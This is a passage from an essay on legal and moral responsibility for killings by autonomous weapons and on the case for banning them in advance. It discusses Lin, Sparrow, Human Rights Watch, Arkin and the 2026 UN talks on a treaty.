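| Commander | Put the robot on a busy civilian road, against the manual | 30% | $300,000 |

If the camera manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the family may lose $100,000. Many jurisdictions avoid this through joint and several liability, which lets the family collect the whole million from any one of the parties. That party must then seek the others' shares from them.

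Lin and colleagues considered three other models, which would divide the bill differently:

- **Agency.** An athlete is bound by a contract that the athlete's agent signs. If the robot acts as the army's agent, the army owes the family everything. The group found this model inviting, especially for remotely operated robots, but warned that it could burden owners too heavily and let manufacturers off too lightly.
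- **Quasi-persons.** Children have some of the rights and duties of adults, and the law usually shields them from punishment. The group thought robots might one day have a similar status. But a robot has no savings, so any share of the fault that a court gave it would come out of the family's compensation unless somebody paid on its behalf, as a parent might.
- **Corporations.** The law already punishes one kind of non-human, although a corporation famously has "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Fines work because corporations exist to make money. Robots do have bodies, but destroying one is like putting down a dangerous dog, which protects the public without punishing anybody.

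Dividing fault among several parties works well for awarding compensation but badly for establishing criminal guilt. If four parties were each somewhat careless, their combined fault does not make any of them a murderer, and a criminal court might properly convict none of them.

### Human Rights Watch and the missing defendant

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the most thorough legal case that nobody would be held responsible for these deaths. The two organizations doubt that the family would get even the money, at least in an American court. The US military is immune from lawsuits over wartime combat and over acts in foreign countries. Its contractors are immune if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. The software company might lose that protection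 because it said nothing about dust, but contractors are also immune for acts committed in wartime. Together, these immunities could block all four payments in the table.

A commander who sends out a robot intending it to massacre civilians is guilty of a war crime, and Human Rights Watch accepts this. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the killing. Lawyers might then turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes superiors who knew, or had reason to know, about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this doctrine to robots. A robot has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime for which its superior could answer. The commander may not have known what the robot would do. The robot may act too fast for anyone to stop it, and nobody can punish it. Finally, a commander who loses the communications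 link has no effective control over the robot.

The robot's lack of a guilty mind is an obstacle only if we treat the robot as a soldier. If we treat it as a weapon, we can ask whether the commander committed a crime by using it. Human Rights Watch replies that the commander would seldom have foreseen the deaths, let alone intended them. That may not always be a defence, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court, however, generally requires intent and knowledge.

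Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful killing by one robot puts commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It should, at least where the robots run the same software and so probably share the fault. Commanders would then find it much harder to plead ignorance after a later killing, though this would not help establish responsibility for the first.

Lin spoke to a United Nations meeting on these weapons in Geneva the following week. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) asked whether governments could solve the accountability problem by assigning a responsible party. He said this might be unfair to that party but would give victims someone from whom to demand a remedy. In 2008 he and his colleagues had called the commanding officer "rightly to blame", but now he was separating who must answer for a killing from who is at fault. His concession that assigning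 responsibility might be unfair is close to what Sparrow had said about blaming the commander.

How unfair it is to hold someone responsible depends on who they are and what the penalty is. Imprisoning a captain for a death that no captain could have foreseen is a grave injustice, but making the state pay is hardly unjust, since it chose the weapon and benefits from it. Human Rights Watch agrees that responsibility is fairly easy to assign to a state, but rightly argues that compensation without fault neither deters individuals nor gives victims an acknowledgment that anybody wronged them. Still, a government that paid, published a full account and named the officials who approved the weapon would give relatives most of what Sparrow says they deserve.

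### Is the chain of command enough?

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that armies already know how to handle subordinates they do not fully control. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it spreads responsibility over many people. A general answers for approving the weapon, an officer for where and when it is used, and an engineer for certifying it. None of them has to answer for the whole killing. This is fairer than the 2008 reply, which places nearly all the responsibility on one commander.

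On Schulzke's account, nobody is guilty if a robot kills a prisoner even though everyone in the chain did their job properly. If a well-trained and well-led soldier murders a prisoner, by contrast, the soldier is guilty even if the superiors are innocent. Schulzke can make cases without a guilty person rarer by giving more people more duties, but can't eliminate them.

By Sparrow's own standard, though, such a gap condemns the weapon only if it is typical. Most unlawful killings by robots might involve somebody who skipped a test, ignored a warning or chose a crowded road. Responsibility is also less certain in human warfare than the critics suggest. In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime because, it said, none of them had known it was a hospital.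 Responsibility gaps are a good reason to demand clear duties and published investigations before anyone deploys these weapons, but a weaker reason to think the weapons are always wrong.

### When people approve what software suggests

Sparrow thought that requiring a human operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expected the requirement to erode, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. He also saw that a version of the problem arises even when people still make the decision to attack. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on a display in which a computer has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, it is not obvious how much the pilot is to blame.

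The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises the same difficulty, although it did not involve an autonomous weapon in this sense. The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps people analyse intelligence and choose targets, but its part in the strike is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. He also cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November,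 the Pentagon had not released its findings. It is certainly unclear who is to blame, but software may not be the main reason. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), say that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, the platform may hold better evidence of who had a warning than a paper file would, and the Pentagon could publish it.

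## Should autonomous weapons be banned in advance?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does not think clear duties and published investigations would be enough. It wants a treaty, but it has changed its mind about what the treaty should contain. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous robots could not meet the requirements of the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2016) still called for a complete prohibition and answered 16 objections to it. But Human Rights Watch (2024) described the campaign, which it had co-founded and which then had more than 250 member organisations, as seeking a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons.

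The Campaign would now prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits, such as where and for how long they may operate. Ships could probably keep Phalanx guns that shoot down missiles, but the Korean sentry gun could not be used in automatic mode because it targets people.

### The Campaign's case

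Engineers may one day disprove the 2012 claim that robots cannot follow the laws of war, but the Campaign's better arguments do not depend on that claim.

One argument for a ban concerns dignity. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argued that the law already assumes a human being will judge whether to take a life, much as it assumes a human judge in a criminal trial. An autonomous weapon kills whoever fits a description that engineers and officers chose beforehand, perhaps months earlier. Nobody considers the particular person it targets, and a man who picked up a rifle to hand it in cannot explain that. Campaigners add that his family may then find nobody to blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

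They also appeal to the Martens Clause, a rule from 1899 that the laws of humanity and the public conscience still apply in cases no treaty covers. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in Ipsos polls for the Campaign about six in ten respondents opposed using them. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance.

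The arms-race argument is more practical. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter from AI researchers warning that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear bombs, which need uranium or plutonium that is hard to obtain, autonomous weapons need cheap parts and software, so once the major armies mass-produce them, they will reach warlords and terrorists too.

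The Campaign cites the ban on blinding lasers in reply to those who doubt that states would give up a weapon before using it. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although China was already marketing one and the United States was developing several. No army had used such weapons widely before the ban, and none has since.

### From 2008 to 2011

The Cal Poly group initially held a very different view. In 2008 Lin and colleagues wrote that a country that banned autonomous robots by itself would achieve little "except to handicap that nation". Other countries would keep developing them, and could copy an American robot if they captured one intact. The dangers also seemed to Lin and colleagues too distant to justify a pause in research.

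They did consider one ban of their own, on building any robot that could choose its final goals. They thought this might be the only sure way to prevent robots from one day demanding rights, but warned that international bans of this kind are hard to enforce.

None of this is an argument against a treaty, which would bind rivals too. Lin and colleagues expected that the spread of these weapons would require new treaties. They suggested that if the United States developed the weapons first, it would have more leverage to stop others from getting them. They acknowledged one problem with this, which is that every nation thinks it is the moral one. Another is that the United States failed to get an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons even when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

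Ronald Arkin was in one respect closer to the Campaign than the group was. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he supported a moratorium on deployment until the weapons met international standards, as a UN human rights investigator had just proposed. He opposed a pre-emptive ban because it might end research that could save civilians. The group rejected a different moratorium, a hypothetical one that would have stopped research.

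By then Arkin and Lin had written about the question together, with Gary Marchant, Allenby and seven others. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011) called for a national and international discussion before any army deployed lethal autonomous robots. It reviewed several ways to govern the weapons, from changes in national policy and rules of engagement to treaties and voluntary codes of conduct, and took no side on Sparrow's argument about responsibility. Marchant, a law professor and the lead author, told his university's news service that they were not saying states should ban military robots (ASU News, *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots*).

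The eleven assumed that armies would eventually use autonomous robots in war. If that is certain, a treaty can at most delay their use or regulate it.

### Lin at the United Nations

In April 2015 Lin testified in Geneva on whether autonomous weapons violate the right to life or the Martens Clause. He was addressing a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty to which states had added the laser ban. The German ambassador who chaired the meeting had invited him, according to *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, an essay version of his testimony in Defense One.

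A combatant's right to life is an odd idea, since the enemy may lawfully kill him at almost any time. Lin took critics to mean a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely, and he thought "human dignity" was a better name for it. Even a murderer who has forfeited his life is entitled to a humane execution. But dignity is a vague idea, and plenty of undignified behaviour is legal, with Lin giving lying and adultery as examples.

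Lin said in his talk that critics of autonomous weapons believe dignity requires accountability, remedy and respect. He spent much of the talk questioning that view, though a widely copied summary attributes it to him. He suggested that accountability and remedy might need only a rule that assigns a responsible party. He considered respect a harder problem, because a computer does not understand what it is to kill someone.

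But Lin doubted that war requires such respect. Few soldiers think about an enemy's hopes and fears before they shoot, and some shoot out of hatred. He accepted that a robot can't act for moral reasons, which Ryan Jenkins and his co-authors treated as an objection to the weapons. Lin thought it showed that the standard didn't apply to robots, and in the essay he called applying it a "category mistake". Nobody requires a bullet, a guided missile or even a dog used in war to be considerate, though a dog is conscious.

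Part of the critics' complaint is that nobody chooses whom an autonomous weapon attacks, and these analogies don't address it. The soldier who fires the bullet has chosen whom to shoot, and the handler usually chooses whom the dog attacks. Lin came closer to answering the critics when he suggested that the people who design the weapon and order its use could do the moral reflection earlier.

How far that works depends on how much those people have decided. An officer who sends a weapon against a column of tanks in an empty valley for one afternoon has decided nearly everything that matters, but he has decided very little if he releases it over a city for a week to look for "fighters". The Campaign's newer demand for limits on area and time reflects this difference much better than a ban on all autonomous weapons would.

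### Two German rulings

Lin then used two German court rulings to show that it is not absurd to put dignity ahead of security. A 2005 law had allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists were about to fly into a building. The constitutional court struck down the law in 2006, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and traded their lives for those of a larger number of people. In 2004 the court had ruled against a law on bugging suspects' homes, reasoning that people must be able to speak freely at home.

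Lin admitted that the parallels with autonomous weapons were not obvious, but he suggested one. German law forbids treating people as numbers, and a computer handles only ones and zeros and does not recognise people as people. This argument is weak. A hospital's computer also stores patients as ones and zeros, and this does not violate their dignity. The court was worried about officials who weigh lives by counting them, which a human general can also do.

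The airliner ruling also gives the Campaign only limited support. The court said that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because doing so holds them responsible for their own choices. An enemy soldier is in some ways more like the attacker than the passenger, although a conscript has chosen much less. The ruling applies better to civilians. Attacking a general when five bystanders are expected to die too is roughly what the court condemned, whether an autonomous weapon or a human commander makes the decision.

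### Evil in themselves

In discussing the Martens Clause, Lin considered weapons that are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, such as poison and exploding bullets. He agreed that being hunted by a robot would be creepy, but asked why a clean shot from a machine should be less dignified than a shot from a person that blows off part of your face.

He thought a better argument might be the one he had put to the intelligence agencies in 2011, that the weapons could be too accurate. He also asked whether a robot, which has no life to protect, needs to kill when wounding would do. Arkin's best argument, that a robot can take risks, rests on the same fact. But the question supports a rule about how much force a robot uses, and a machine that shot to wound would satisfy that rule while still choosing its own targets.

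Lin warned against "doing ethics by survey alone" when appealing to the public conscience, since majorities have supported racist policies. Public opinion can also change with circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were building them. The majority the Campaign cites might therefore disappear within the first weeks of a war.

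Lin said that unless someone makes these principles more precise, they amount to a "yuck" factor, the kind of disgust that once turned people against organ transplants and blood transfusions. He also worried that the principles would extend to other technologies. Cyberweapons are more clearly outside human control than robots are, he said, yet hardly anyone in the debate had mentioned them. On some accounts, a self-driving car that chooses which of two people to hit might also violate human dignity.

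The worry about cyberweapons is fair, but it may only show that cyberweapons need rules too. Lin concluded that the principles were reasonable but needed more work before they could support a ban or moratorium. He did not say that a ban would be wrong.

### After the testimony

Later that year Lin told the website io9 that he sympathized with a ban on moral grounds but found it hard to imagine how one could happen. He said armies could adapt almost any AI research, from self-driving cars to chatbots, and that it was "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". Stanford CIS's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reprints his remarks.

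Lin's practical doubt and the Campaign's arms-race argument both rest on the fact that autonomous weapons need nothing rare, so they will spread and inspectors will struggle to find them. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can prohibit a weapon without closing the industry behind it. But a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify, because a nerve agent leaves traces, while a remotely piloted drone may need only a software update to become autonomous.

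In 2016 Jenkins and Duncan Purves weakened the dignity argument further. Robert Sparrow had argued in *Robots and Respect* that sending a machine to kill people fails to express the respect we owe them even as enemies. In an article with the same main title, Jenkins and Purves replied that autonomous weapons do not differ on this point from weapons everyone accepts. A sailor who launches a cruise missile at a barracks hundreds of miles away does not know who is inside. If launching the missile is compatible with respecting them, it is hard to see why sending an autonomous weapon would not be. They added that if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, using robots may be the respectful choice.

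The cruise missile comparison is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the two men's earlier objection about acting for moral reasons, because it treats the robot as the commander's tool. They can hold both views by saying that respect depends on whoever sends the robot while the machine chooses the target, but then the earlier objection loses much of its intuitive appeal. The point about civilians also depends on Arkin's forecast coming true, and it doesn't address the dignity of enemy soldiers, which Sparrow was mainly defending.

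Lin does not seem to have become a regular speaker at the CCW. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's public list of talks, which the group says is incomplete, includes three expert meetings that Lin attended in Geneva in 2014, all convened by the UN's disarmament research institute. It also includes a panel alongside the CCW's November 2015 meeting, without naming a speaker. The list has no talks on autonomous weapons in 2025 or 2026, and the group's recent workshops, at the Vatican and in Singapore, were about robot cooks.

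### Does waiting forfeit prevention?

Lin asked at the UN whether anyone could identify what is inhumane about autonomous weapons as clearly as they could for landmines, which maim children, or nuclear weapons. Campaigners reply that it will be too late for prevention by the time anyone can. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal that opposes a complete ban, summarizes their argument that states will be hard to stop once they have the technology, so others must act before its military value is proven.

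The history of landmines supports the campaigners' case for a ban in advance. When most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, the harm was clear because mines had been injuring children for decades. Late bans are also fragile. In 2011, Marchant and colleagues counted 37 countries outside the mine treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared Russia.

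The ban on blinding lasers is a harder example for both sides to use. It shows that states can act in time, but the Red Cross could say in one sentence what was wrong with these weapons, which is what Lin was asking for. Armies also gave up little, because they kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. With autonomous weapons, the objection is to how the weapon selects its victims, and generals expect these weapons to be very useful.

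Campaigners can make a clear charge of inhumanity, which is that nobody may be there to accept a surrender. Marchant and colleagues describe Iraqi soldiers in 1991 who waved makeshift white flags at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. Surrendering this way could work because people were watching the drone's pictures. A fully autonomous weapon would have to recognise the flags itself, and if it couldn't, using it against people would be inhumane in a way anybody can understand. Engineers might solve this problem, though, so this objection supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

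But Lin asked for more than arms control usually requires. In 1967 states agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, before anyone had done so, because they wanted to avoid a dangerous arms race. Nobody had to show that a bomb in orbit was more inhumane than one in a silo. Lin allowed that fear of a dystopian future could justify a ban if somebody defended it properly, and the arms-race argument is an attempt to do that. His testimony barely addresses this argument because he had been asked about rights. His criticisms therefore do not answer the Campaign's strongest argument, and the problem of verification remains unsolved.

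A mistaken ban could lead to the deaths of civilians whom better robots might have saved. The Yale comment takes this risk seriously because it assumes the purpose of the laws of war is to reduce suffering. But states can lift a moratorium if the robots turn out well, while they can't recall software that has already spread to many armies. This makes Arkin's moratorium more attractive than a permanent ban or no restriction, provided somebody can check compliance.

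### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Time to ban autonomous weapons in advance is running out. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that their use is growing in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. The trend is hard to dispute, although he includes drones in general, many of which people still pilot remotely.

Most governments say they want rules. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on these weapons by 161 votes to 3 in November 2024, and that the full Assembly adopted it by 166 to 3 in December. The committee's vote a year later was 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states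 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities are large but have barely changed in two years, and the resolutions are not binding.

The CCW could produce binding rules, but it works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block them. In September 2026 its members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The next step was supposed to come at the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. By the middle of that week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

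*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed and openly partisan account of what happened next. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

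States therefore have two years to draft, by consensus, an instrument that may or may not be binding. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the Swiss chair called this a significant achievement and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. The Campaign's director said the delay put civilians at risk. The outcome counts against the group's 2008 suggestion that an American lead would give the United States the leverage to stop these weapons from spreading, because the country has spent heavily on the technology and is using its influence to resist binding limits.

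Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework. Supporters of the mine ban went outside it in the 1990s, when CCW members would agree only to restrictions. A treaty made that way would not bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, so its members would face some of the handicap that the group described in 2008. It might still help by making it harder for arms companies to find customers and for armies to find allies who will fight beside them.
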